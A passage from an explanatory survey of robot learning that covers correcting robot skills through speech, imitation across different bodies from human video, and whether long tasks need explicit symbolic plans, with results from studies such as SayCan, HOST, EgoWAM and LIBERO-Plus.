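### Correcting a skill by speech

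A person who explains a task to a robot may leave something out and notice only when the robot performs the task. Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues, in *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills*, added a way to correct DIARC's scripts. In one example, the instructor has forgotten to include the last step of a squat. When he asks the robot to describe a squat, it says that it raises its arms, crouches and stands up. He tells it to lower its arms after standing up, and it changes the script immediately.

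This works because the script is a list of separate steps, α₁; α₂; …; αₙ, with explicit conditions that must hold before, during and after the action. An instruction can insert, delete or replace any of these. Replacing step k with a new step γ gives

α₁; …; αₖ₋₁; γ; αₖ₊₁; …; αₙ,

and leaves the rest unchanged. In another example, a robot passes a knife by moving it straight forward and drops it out of reach. The instructor tells it to replace "move the knife forward" with "move the knife toward me", and the script now works wherever the person is. A neural network that stored the same skill as millions of numbers would have no single place to make that change.

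Frasca and colleagues generated 50 scripts at random and made nine changes to each. All 450 results matched those they had worked out by hand. This confirms that the editing procedure works, but not that a person will ask for the right change. In an online study, 31 people watched videos of robots making mistakes, such as emptying a plate into the trash with the knife and fork still on it. For this mistake, 93% chose the right correction from a list, compared with 83% for a badly set table and 77% for a mistake involving a knife. Between 53% and 67%, depending on the task, preferred to give the correction in ordinary language rather than through a programming language or a graphical interface. The researchers didn't offer demonstration as an option, and no participant corrected a robot.

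Correcting one script can also break another that uses it. For example, if an exercise with several arms-up squats uses the squat script, changing that script to lower the arms after each squat will spoil the exercise. DIARC keeps the old script if a correction changes its conditions or effects, but overwrites it if only the steps change, as they do here. At least 90% of the people in the study wanted a robot to tell them if a change might affect its other behaviour. Frasca and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

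### What the robot must know before the lesson

All these robots begin with a lot of knowledge. Rosie can learn from examples which objects are red, but its designers had to provide the idea that objects have a colour, a size and a shape. It also has to know some actions and their effects. If it doesn't know the effects, it can follow instructions but can't explain them, as the delivery to David showed. It uses a goal to determine when to stop.

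The robot also has to keep track of the conversation. Suppose an instructor is teaching Instructo-Soar to grasp a blue block that isn't made of metal, and says, "If the blue block is metal, then pick up the magnet." The program has to recognise that the instruction is about a different situation, store it as part of the task it is learning, and wait for the next step rather than fetch the magnet.

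Finally, the robot must recognise what it does not know. Instructo-Soar and Rosie ask a question when they reach an impasse, a point where their knowledge does not determine what to do next. They ask fewer questions as they learn more. But Huffman and Laird note that some gaps never cause an impasse, for example when the robot does a task correctly but inefficiently. A wrong rule that always gives an answer is more dangerous, because a robot that has learned "paper goes to the bin" has no reason to ask about the lodger's envelope.

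### What language models changed

The older programs could process only a limited range of sentences, and people had to supply most of the knowledge behind their explanations. A language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text, can process ordinary phrasing and already contains much everyday knowledge. It can suggest a sponge for a spilled drink without anyone having written a rule about spills, but it may do so even when there is no sponge in the house.

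SayCan, a system that Google researchers presented in 2022, addressed this by combining two estimates. A language model estimated how likely each of the robot's skills was to be a useful next step, and a second network estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the current situation. The robot multiplied the two and chose the skill with the highest result. Suppose the language model gives "fetch the mop" 0.6 and "fetch the sponge" 0.3, but the mop is locked away, so fetching it has a 0.05 chance of success, compared with 0.8 for the sponge. The products are 0.03 for the mop and 0.24 for the sponge, so the robot fetches the sponge.

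Code as Policies, from the same year, had a language model turn a request into a short program that called the robot's existing functions for seeing and moving. A program can contain loops and conditions, neither of which Rosie could learn.

More recent systems use speech at several levels. A person can talk the VLA π0.7 through a job one subtask at a time, and FLEX turns a spoken correction into a change to the features of a reward function. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025) review other systems that change a robot's movements in response to corrections while it works, and object that a person who corrects one movement at a time often can't see or change the whole plan.

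Their own system lets people revise the whole plan before the robot moves. It first extracts a plan from one video of a person doing the task. The plan is a sequence of grasps and movements, with each target position stored as numbers. The system translates the numbers into phrases such as "plate center, touching, turning 90°", which the user can read on a screen. The user asks aloud for a change, and the language model GPT-4o edits the plan. The user can request more changes or go back to the previous version. Once the user is satisfied, the system turns the phrases back into numbers and the robot carries out the plan.

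In one trial, the robot knocked a jug against the glass because the system had misjudged the position of the jug's spout in the video. A researcher asked it to pour without touching the glass, and the model changed the spout's position from "below" the rim to "above" it. When she asked for less water, it reduced the tilt from 90 to 60 degrees. In another trial, the robot had to wipe a tray but kept lifting the sponge off the surface and then pressing too hard. When the researcher explained that the task was to clean a tray with a sponge, the model inferred that the sponge should stay in contact with the tray. It also made the arm more yielding, which she hadn't asked for.

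Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, then used the system to extend a plan that cleaned only part of a tray. All of them ended up with a plan that cleaned the whole tray, after an average of 2.4 requests each. Of the 24 requests, they rated the results of four as only partly satisfactory and three as unsatisfactory. After an unsatisfactory result, they went back to the previous version and tried again.

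Merlo and colleagues also tested 20 requests to pour more or less water, and judged that the model handled 17 of them well. One failure was "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?", which calls for more water. The model poured less, perhaps because of the word "less". Another was "Could you stop before the glass gets too full?", where the model only made the jug tilt back more slowly. To follow this request, the robot would have to check how full the glass is while pouring, and this system's plans cannot include such checks. GPT-4o also wrote the 20 requests, and real users' requests might be harder to interpret.

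### Vague, impossible and ungrounded instructions

People leave things out when they give instructions, especially what seems obvious to them. The usual solution is for the robot to ask, but questions take up the teacher's time, and Instructo-Soar asks the instructor to confirm nearly every guess. Huffman and Laird observe that human students ask for much less confirmation and instead jump to conclusions that they revise later. A robot could do the same where mistakes do little harm, and save its questions for cases like the half-full cup.

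Asking does not help if the robot is confident in a wrong interpretation, as the model that poured less water was. A person who reads the changed plan can catch this kind of mistake, which is a strong reason to show the plan before the robot acts. Checking becomes harder as plans get longer. Merlo and colleagues expect that adding conditions and parallel steps to their plans will also make them harder for non-experts to follow.

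A language model may also propose sensible-sounding steps that the robot cannot carry out. SayCan's second estimate is one check against this, and a planning program that tests every precondition, as in PDDL-ART, is another. Such a check can also reject steps that are possible. In one of Frasca and colleagues' examples, a robot picks up a knife and then says that it can't hand the knife over because it isn't holding it. Nobody had told the robot that picking something up results in holding it, and the instructor fixed the problem by supplying that effect in one sentence.

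A robot can handle words correctly without connecting them to what is in front of it. A language model can write a good plan for a kitchen it has never seen, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) may ignore the wording of a command. DIARC makes the connection by defining a new word using words that its vision system can already match to what it sees, such as "orange" and "knife". This works only if the robot starts with enough of those words.

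Laird and colleagues recommend combining speech with showing, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. If Rosie doesn't know the word "red", it asks the instructor to show it red objects. To teach it the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, the instructor can build the finished stack by hand and say which relations matter. Rosie learns the goal from the stack and ignores the hand movements that built it. A parent could teach the family's robot about the envelope in much the same way, by putting the envelope next to real rubbish and explaining that the handwriting is a reason to ask.

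## Learning from a teacher with a different body

When Rosie learns the Tower of Hanoi from a finished stack, the difference between the instructor's fingers and the robot's gripper doesn't matter. A robot that must also learn the movements needs a way to match a person's body to its own. Some researchers define the match themselves, for instance by choosing which points on a hand correspond to the gripper, while others have the robot learn it from data.

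Nehaniv and Dautenhahn call this the correspondence problem, and *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, repeats their definition. Roughly, a robot observes a demonstrator start in some state and pass through a series of sub-goals, each of which can be a state, an action or an effect on the surroundings. The robot must find and carry out actions with its own body that lead from a corresponding starting state through corresponding sub-goals. A person imitating someone of a different height faces a mild form of the same problem.

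The definition leaves open what "corresponding" means.

### One cup, three imitations

Suppose a parent stands at the sink holding a cup, with the elbow bent at a right angle. The upper arm is 30 cm long, and so is the forearm with the hand. Seen from above, the hand is 30√2 ≈ 42 cm from the shoulder. The parent straightens the arm, turning the shoulder so that the cup moves in a straight line, 18 cm forward into the sink.

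The robot has an arm with two segments of 45 cm, and its shoulder is where the parent's was. It can copy the movement in three ways:

- **Joint angles.** The robot takes up the parent's pose and opens its elbow by 90 degrees. Its arm is half as long again, so the cup travels 26 cm, starts further out, and overshoots the sink.
- **Hand path.** The gripper carries the cup along the same 18 cm line. To do this, the robot opens its elbow by only 27 degrees.
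- **Final result.** The cup has to end up in the sink, and the robot can take any route or use its other arm.

A robot that infers the parent's goal would choose the third, but what counts as the same result can be ambiguous. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues' *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms* distinguishes three ways of matching where an object ends up. Suppose the robot's cup starts 20 cm further left than the parent's did, and the washing-up bowl and the dish rack have also moved. The robot could move the cup by the same distance in the same direction, and miss the sink by 20 cm. It could put the cup in the same spot where the parent put it. Or it could put the cup in the same position relative to the bowl and the rack. All three give the same result if everything starts in its original place. Otherwise, someone generally has to choose between them, and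 in this system the engineers chose in advance.

### A robot that builds its own table of matches

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, objected that other researchers either supplied a mapping made for one pair of bodies or assumed that both bodies were the same. Their alternative, ALICE, has the imitator build up a table of matching actions by trial and error:

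1. The imitator observes one of the demonstrator's actions, including the pose it led to and its effect.
2. It looks for a similar observation in its table.
3. It generates one or more possible actions of its own. In the arm experiments below, it picks these at random.
4. It scores the best new action and the stored one with a measure of mismatch, and carries out the better one.
5. If the new action was better, it updates the table.

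ALICE was first tried on a chessboard, with the pieces treated as agents with different bodies. Suppose a knight has to copy a queen that moves one square forward. The knight needs three moves, and every first move takes it further from the target. An imitator that only accepted moves bringing it closer would never start. ALICE therefore also searches the knight's past moves for a sequence that produced the right displacement. A bishop can't copy this move at all, because it always stays on squares of one colour.

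The next experiments used simulated arms that moved in a plane and left a trail of paint. At each step, an arm could turn each joint by 10 degrees in either direction or leave it where it was. The researchers could compare two arms by their poses, by the turns of their joints, or by their paint trails. For trails, the mismatch between a displacement (x₁, y₁) and another (x₂, y₂) is

μ = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

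The choice between copying the joint movements and copying the tip's trail matters when the arms differ in size. If an outstretched arm with three segments of length 20 turns every joint by 10 degrees, its tip moves 20.7 units. If an arm half the size makes the same turns, its tip moves only 10.4 units. The small arm has copied the joint movements perfectly, but its tip is 10.4 units short of the large arm's trail.

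Alissandrakis and colleagues then tested whether one robot could pass a behaviour to another. An arm with three segments of length 20 drew a looping pattern. A second arm, with two segments of length 30, learned to imitate it, and a third arm, built like the first, learned from the second. Both imitators compared their joint turns with those of the arm they were copying. The second arm's pattern looked different from the original, but the third arm reproduced the original perfectly. This is only one example, and the researchers warn that transmission could be impossible if the intermediate arm's body distorts the pattern too much. For instance, an arm with two joints can't pass on three independent joint movements.

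Other experiments tested what helped an imitating arm learn. The arm made far smaller errors when it returned to the starting pose after each pass through the pattern, because otherwise it wandered into poses unrelated to the pattern. It also learned faster when it treated similar observations as the same. Recording its own pose in each entry slowed learning at first, because this multiplies the number of possible entries by 36 for every joint, or by 46,656 for three joints. The researchers expect the pose information to allow finer control eventually.

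ALICE also coped with a changing body. One arm grew from half the demonstrator's size to full size during the lessons and still learned the pattern. Another arm learned the pattern and then shrank. Its imitation broke down when the arm became too short, but recovered when the arm grew again. The results were very poor when the researchers compared paint trails instead of joint turns.

ALICE shows that a robot can learn which of its actions best match those of a different body. But the researchers still chose how to measure the mismatch, and the imitator received the demonstrator's joint angles as exact numbers, which a robot watching a person through a camera would have to estimate. The simulation also ignored collisions, so an arm could pass through itself.

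### Human video as one more body

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large policy could learn how human movements correspond to a robot's without a special method for aligning the two. They used π0.5, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, and treated human video as recordings from another robot.

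People recorded 14 hours of themselves doing the tasks, wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software estimated how the head camera moved and located 17 points on each hand. The researchers described each hand's movement in the same form as a gripper's, as a series of positions and orientations relative to where it was at the start. They did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the model learned when to open and close the gripper from robot recordings only.

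They trained the model further on an equal mixture of these recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. In each of four tests, only the human recordings showed the thing being tested:

| Task | Shown only by people | Trained on robot data | Trained on robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
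| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs into cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of attempts that succeeded, and the last two give the share of objects or eggs that the robot put in the right place.

In the egg test, unlike the others, people added a task rule. The robot recordings already showed how to pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but not that eggs should be sorted by colour. The model trained on those recordings placed eggs in the two cartons more or less at random. After training on the human videos, it placed four more eggs correctly on average. The robot had therefore learned a sorting rule from people without anyone writing it down.

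The score doesn't show exactly which rule the robot learned. "Brown eggs go in the left carton" and "brown eggs go with other brown eggs" produce the same behaviour until somebody swaps two partly filled cartons. The rule also depended on colour, which was visible in every camera image. It would be harder to learn from videos of people clearing a table that an envelope belongs to the lodger.

### Why varied robot data mattered

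Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models pretrained on different amounts of robot data. They varied the diversity of this data, meaning the number of combinations of scene and task, from none to all of their data for the target robots. They then added data from many other kinds of robot.

The human recordings did not help when the model had no pretraining, or pretraining with only a quarter of the full diversity. On the dresser task, they did not help even at half the diversity and may have hurt performance. They helped at three quarters and above, and helped most when the pretraining included data from other robots. On egg sorting, more varied pretraining did little for a model then trained only on robot recordings, but it made the human recordings much more useful.

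The researchers also compared the patterns of activity that human and robot recordings produced inside the network. The two formed separate groups when the network had little pretraining and overlapped when it had more. This fits the explanation that the network had learned to represent what was happening regardless of whose hand was doing it. But this is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't separate the groups again to see whether the skill disappeared.

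Human demonstrations helped about as much as demonstrations from a different robot. For the table-clearing task, Kareer and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations on a UR5 arm and used them to train a policy for an ARX arm. These demonstrations improved the policy, as the human ones had, but neither helped as much as demonstrations recorded on the ARX itself. With human data alone, the policy reached 25% on this task, compared with 65% with data from the target robot. On the egg and dresser tasks, human data worked nearly as well as data from the target robot. π0.7 also succeeded at tasks on robots that had never done them, which is further evidence that a policy can carry skills from one robot to another.

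Researchers set up part of the match in these experiments themselves, and the rest was learned. They chose the palm, middle finger and ring finger together to stand for the gripper. They also asked people to repeat each task in separate takes, as teleoperators do, and to keep their hands in view.

### Following a single video

A family would rather not record hours of video to teach a robot each new chore. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches one video of a person doing an unfamiliar task and then attempts the task without further training.

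People and robots work at different speeds, which makes it hard for a robot to follow a video of a person. Suppose a parent reaches for a cup in one second and carries it to the sink in three, while the robot needs eight seconds for each part. Three eighths of the way through their attempts, the parent is already carrying the cup but the robot is still reaching for it. A robot that matched its attempt to the video by the fraction of time elapsed would try to carry a cup it had not yet picked up.

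HOST matches them by progress through the task instead. It learned to do this from pairs of recordings of the same task, without anyone labelling which frames belonged together. Compared with points that people had marked by hand, its alignment was off by 0.6% of the task on average, while matching by clock time was off by 7.9%. When the robot works, it goes through three stages:

1. It estimates how far it has got in the task shown in the video.
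2. It predicts what its own cameras should show as the next part of the task unfolds.
3. It works out the movements that would produce those images.

Chen and colleagues tested HOST on 50 tasks that required skills missing from its training data, with 20 attempts at each. It had some success on every task, and they report an average success rate of 62% on new tasks. On a subset of the tasks, the best competing method that also used one video scored 43 percentage points lower. The best model trained further on 50 robot demonstrations per task reached 56%. Collecting and training on the demonstrations took at least four hours per task, while HOST needed about 29 seconds for a new video. The extra training also made the other models worse at tasks they could already do, a problem HOST avoided because its parameters stayed the same.

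Removing parts of the system showed how much the alignment contributed. The model succeeded 21% of the time when it received the whole video at once, 29% when it received only the part selected by clock time, and 45% when the part was selected by progress. The full system, which also used progress to decide what the robot should predict next, succeeded 62% of the time.

HOST needs only one video for a new task, but it had already learned from 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks and from 5,847 human videos, which the researchers paired with robot recordings of the same tasks. A version that skipped the first stage of training, which used only robot recordings, did poorly. HOST learned its alignment from data, but its designers chose to align progress. They tested it on only one type of robot, with two arms and simple grippers. Video also doesn't show how hard a person is pressing.

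### When copying people makes a robot worse

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EGOWAM*, found that adding human movements to a policy's training can make the policy perform worse. They taught a two-armed robot to put a cup on a saucer, fold a T-shirt and load groceries into a bag. On the cup and T-shirt tasks, a policy trained to copy both people and robots did worse than one trained to copy only robots.

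To correct for the obvious differences between people and the robot, the researchers had already subtracted the movement of the person's head, allowed for people working faster, and rescaled the movements to the robot's reach. But people tended to hold the cup sideways, while the gripper had to grasp it from the front. The policy learned to reach for the cup as people did, which the robot couldn't do.

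Two further tests support this explanation. Human data had helped with the grocery task, presumably because people and robots pick up groceries similarly. When the researchers recorded people picking up groceries in an unusual way, the policy did worse than the one trained only on robot data. For the cup task, human data began to help when a person imitated the robot's viewpoint and grasp, which solved part of the correspondence problem before the robot saw the recording.

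Li and colleagues' remedy is to have the network also predict how the scene will change. A hand and a gripper may hold a cup differently, but both leave it on the saucer. Training minimises

L = L(action) + λ L(scene),

where the first term measures errors in predicting movements, the second measures errors in predicting the scene, and λ sets the weight of the second (here 1). Both terms use human and robot recordings. Researchers call a policy trained in this way a world action model. EgoWAM uses the scene prediction only during training, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

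What the network predicts makes a large difference. Predicting the pixels of a future image helped little, because pixels also show whether the arm is human or robotic. Predicting a more abstract summary of the image worked best for unfamiliar objects and scenes. For familiar ones, predicting how points in the scene would move in three dimensions, after subtracting the camera's movement, worked best. This version also beat the robot-only policy when people had picked up the groceries in the unusual way.

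These results, from 1,800 attempts on a physical robot, seem to contradict those of Kareer and colleagues, who successfully trained robots to copy human movements. Pretraining may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, with 300 to 360 robot demonstrations. Kareer and colleagues also found no benefit from human video when their model had been trained on little robot data. But neither group tested the other's conditions. Li and colleagues add that their method still can't teach a robot a new kind of movement. For example, a policy that could fold T-shirts did not learn from people how to fold shorts.

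### What a hundred times more human data improves

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of an approximately 1,850-hour collection. It did this for a VLA and a world action model, then measured how well each predicted the movements in robot recordings not used in training.

The VLA and the world action model both got better at predicting where the wrist would move. On recordings from a physical robot, the error fell by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the world action model. On simulated recordings, it fell by 14.6% and 9.6%. Their predictions of wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because estimates of hand movements from video are too inaccurate to show small changes, and because human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold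 of the same object.

This suggests that the match is easier to learn for some parts of a movement than for others. A robot can learn from human video roughly where to take a cup, but apparently learns much less about how to adjust its fingers when the cup slips.

The effect on finished tasks was small. In a simulated kitchen, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the world action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each model made 240 attempts, so these gains amount to 13 and 14 more successes, and either could be due to chance. Human recordings cut into complete actions worked better than uncut ones, and detailed descriptions worked better than two-word labels.

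### Describing the movement in words

A compromise is to build in a shared description of movements and let the network learn how each body carries them out. *EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes movements in ordinary words. A simple program turns one second of movement by a hand or gripper into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm, close gripper". It rounds distances to the nearest centimetre and angles to the nearest five degrees, which removes much of the detail that differs between bodies.

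For some of the recordings, the training data also include a text explaining why the movement makes sense, for example that both palms are touching the dough and have to press it against the bowl. The network learns to predict these texts along with the movements, but it produces only movements when it controls the robot.

The researchers tested EgoLAP on a two-armed robot whose arms and cameras were arranged differently from those of any robot in the training data. Over 52 attempts at five kinds of task, it completed 80.1% of the steps on average, counting partial successes. The best version that used numerical codes instead of words scored 44.9 points lower, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance even with so few attempts. Leaving out the explanations also made EgoLAP perform much worse.

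### An experiment to settle the dispute

These studies used different robots, tasks, pretraining and instructions to the people in the videos, so comparing their scores can't show how much of the match researchers have to build in. A direct test would train three versions of one policy on the same recordings:

- One would receive the tracked points on the human hand, with no indication of how they relate to the gripper.
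- One would receive hand movements converted into gripper movements, as in Kareer and colleagues' study.
- One would also learn a shared description, such as how objects move or what the movement is in words.

The researchers would train each version twice, once after pretraining on a few kinds of robot and once after pretraining on many. They would then test it on an unseen robot with a very different body. Some human recordings should show people working naturally, and others should show people imitating the robot. The tasks should include a new object, a new rule and a new movement, because most successes so far involve new objects or rules.

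If robots can learn the match from data, the first version should catch up with the others as the pretraining becomes more varied, even when people work naturally. If the gap remains, some of the match has to be built in. The answer might differ between carrying a cup and handling it with the fingers. If about half of the attempts succeed, the researchers would need roughly 390 attempts per combination to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

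Researchers should also move the sink after training. A robot that still carries the cup 18 cm forward has learned to match the movement, while one that takes it to the sink has learned to match the result. Matching the result is clearly better for clearing a table, but in a dance lesson the robot should match the movement. A policy that had learned from thousands of household chores to match only results would therefore be wrong for the dance lesson.

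## Do long and unfamiliar tasks need an explicit plan?

A robot that can carry one cup to the sink may still fail to clear a table, because it also has to choose the next step, keep track of what it has done, and notice when something has gone wrong. Supporters of explicit plans think the robot needs named steps to do this, especially when nobody has demonstrated the whole task. Supporters of copying expect a large policy to learn the order of the steps from recordings.

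A robot can fail a long task because it performs individual steps badly, even if its planning is good. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. A 15-step task therefore succeeds 86% of the time at 99% reliability per step, but only 12% of the time at 87%. A low score on a long task is weak evidence that the robot needed a plan, unless the researchers also know how reliably it performs single steps.

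### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the Tower of Hanoi. In this version, a simulated robot arm must move a stack of blocks from a left-hand platform to a right-hand one, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. It can place blocks temporarily on a middle platform. The shortest solution for n blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four.

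One system in the comparison was π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers trained two copies further on 300 recordings, half of them complete three-block games and half starting from other legal positions. One copy always received the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received a separate command for each step, such as "Pick the blue block". During the tests, these step commands came from an optimal plan.

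The third system, by contrast, was neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combined neural networks with symbols. It learned from 50 recordings of single moves and none of whole games. It derived operators from these recordings. A planning program used the operators to find the order of the moves, and small neural networks carried them out. All three systems received the same camera images and gripper readings.

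| | Neuro-symbolic system | VLA with one command | VLA with the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

The reliability of single moves accounts for most of the gap on three blocks. If each of the seven moves succeeds 99% of the time, the whole game should succeed 93% of the time. At 87% per move, it should succeed 38% of the time. Both figures are close to the actual results, though partly by luck, because the VLA's failures clustered early in the game. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute the VLA's failures more to inaccurate movements than to making moves in the wrong order. The VLA often retried a missed grasp and missed again.

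The 87% success rate per move doesn't fully explain the four-block result, because it predicts about one success in eight and the VLA had none. The first block has to go to the right-hand platform when there are three blocks, but to the middle one when there are four. Both VLAs took it to the right, as they had in training, and it ended up in the middle only when the gripper dropped it on the way past. The VLA with one command wasn't told where to put the first block, but the other received the correct instruction and did not follow it.

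Fine-tuning each VLA took about 40 hours and used roughly 80 times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system, which was ready after 34 minutes. These figures exclude the energy used to train π0 originally.

### Limits of the comparison

The puzzle suits a planning program unusually well because it has few rules, every relevant fact is visible, and each move is either legal or illegal. Clearing a table, by contrast, involves conditions such as "unless someone is still drinking", which a robot may have no predicate for.

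The neuro-symbolic system also had information that the VLAs lacked. People had labelled its recorded moves and linked the situations before and after them. Its movement networks received only the positions, relative to the gripper, of the objects that mattered for the current step, which probably made precise movements easier to learn. The operators determined which objects mattered, so the symbols may have improved the movements as well as the plan, and the experiment can't separate these two benefits.

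π0 dates from 2024, and Duggan and colleagues used its default training settings. One setting applied a conversion that their data did not need, though they say that switching it off made no qualitative difference. Newer policies with more varied training might do better.

Finding the order of the moves doesn't seem to require operators either. The researchers gave three vision-language models the rules and pictures of the start and the goal. GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts, taking about a minute each time. The other two models, both much smaller, never wrote a valid plan.

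### Policies that repeat what they practised

VLAs had seemed to do far better than this on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, where many score above 90%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where objects start. A policy can therefore score well by memorising movements.

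Researchers altered a task in which a robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the empty spot where it had been. When they replaced the command with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movement as before. In another test, the robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one command asked for both. After larger changes to the objects' positions, the success rates of the vision-language-action models π0 and OpenVLA fell to 0%, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

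In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved, and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Rewording the commands reduced performance less. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%.

These policies stayed reliable when researchers reworded the commands because they barely used the words. With the commands removed altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks and got markedly worse only on the long ones. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, with both in view, its success rate fell almost to zero, and models tended to keep fetching the original object.

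A planner cannot fix this, because it controls such a policy through commands. If it sends "pick up the tomato sauce", the robot fetches the soup. Something similar may have happened in the Tower of Hanoi, when the VLA with the optimal plan moved the first block to the wrong platform.

Later models do better on altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, without training on the alterations. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% after camera changes and 66.0% after changes to the arm's starting pose. Its method describes movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed coordinates, so this improvement did not require a plan. Some weaknesses remain. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a version of OpenVLA-OFT scores 100% on one of 22 tests and 0% on two others.

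### Adding a plan to a learned policy

Several groups have tried to combine a learned policy with explicit steps. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written grammar to split a command into steps from a list of seven actions, such as "pick", "place" and "close". "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes three steps. The VLA receives the current step along with the full command. The system moves to the next step only when a neural network classifies the current one as finished and a simple rule about the gripper is also met. For example, a "pick" counts as finished only while the gripper is holding something.

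With five demonstrations per task, NS-VLA succeeded on 42.0% of LIBERO's long tasks, compared with 29.3% for the same VLA without the added structure. It also outperformed that VLA on LIBERO-Plus (51.8% vs. 45.4%) and on a physical arm (60 vs. 40 successes in 100 attempts).

The plan itself may explain only part of the improvement. Running the trained policy without the plan lowered its success on long tasks from 40.6% to 38.0%, whereas leaving out a stage of practice lowered it to 28.2%. On the physical arm, the gain was also 20 points for single-pick tasks, which had no steps to separate. The plain VLA averaged 29.5% on long tasks, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points across three training runs, so its lower average could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the step names help during training because the policy then learns the same skill from every recording of "pick",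 whatever task it came from.

A fixed list of steps is not enough when the next step depends on someone else. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a task graph with a memory. Each node specifies an instruction, who should carry it out, what must be true beforehand, and what success or failure would look like. The memory logs every change that the cameras confirm. In the paper's example, the robot uncovers a marked board, a person sprays it, and the robot wipes it only after seeing that the person has sprayed it.

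They have not yet tested the whole system. Their first experiment tested whether π0.5 put instruments in the right place when a ring on the camera image marked the spot. It succeeded in all 25 attempts with the ring and in 20 without it. But the commands mentioned only the "highlighted" container, so without the ring the robot had to guess between two containers, and it chose correctly in five of ten attempts. These results show that the robot can use a visual cue, but not whether the graph is useful.

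*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its system first explores a simulated home, using a vision-language model to look for relevant objects and record facts such as "the apple is in the fridge". A language model then writes a plan one word fragment at a time, and the system allows only continuations that lead to an action whose preconditions hold. For example, the model cannot write "put the plate in the dishwasher" while the dishwasher is closed. After each action, the system updates the facts using the action's effects. A search program compares possible continuations by how close they bring the robot to the goal.

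With a vision-language model of nine billion parameters, the system succeeded on 99.5% of 200 tasks in the simulator VirtualHome and 97.8% of 134 tasks in ALFWorld. A model three times as large that chose each action directly from camera images succeeded on 62.5% and 26.9%. In ALFWorld, the success rate was 32.3% when the system blocked impossible actions without searching ahead, 29.2% when it searched without blocking, and 95.5% when it did both. Most of the remaining failures began with perception errors, such as the model overlooking a fork on a table.

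This is good evidence that an explicit plan helps when the difficulty lies in choosing actions. But the researchers supplied the preconditions and effects. In these simulators, "pick up the fork" is also a single command, so the system never had to position a gripper and could not make the inaccurate movements that ruined so many attempts at the Tower of Hanoi.

### Policies without a supplied plan

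Some policies complete long tasks without an explicit plan. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a VLA called FLOWER on two simulated tasks with five stages each. In one task, the stages always came in the same order: rotate a block, push it, move a slider, flip a switch and light a bulb. FLOWER completed all five stages in 90.6% of attempts at this task.

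In the other task, FLOWER had to open a drawer, put a block inside, then lift a second block and stack it. It completed the first three stages 90.8% of the time but all five only 15.9%. Stacking is also a delicate movement, so the drop doesn't prove that FLOWER lost track of the task.

Pan and colleagues then used a method called ENAP to extract a state machine from FLOWER. A state machine is a set of stages with rules for moving between them. ENAP works as follows:

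1. It groups similar patterns of activity inside the network, and each group becomes a symbol.
2. It compares the histories of symbols and actions, and merges histories that lead to similar continuations into one stage.
3. For each stage and symbol, it records which stage tends to follow and the average movement.
4. It trains a small network to correct the average movement using the current images.

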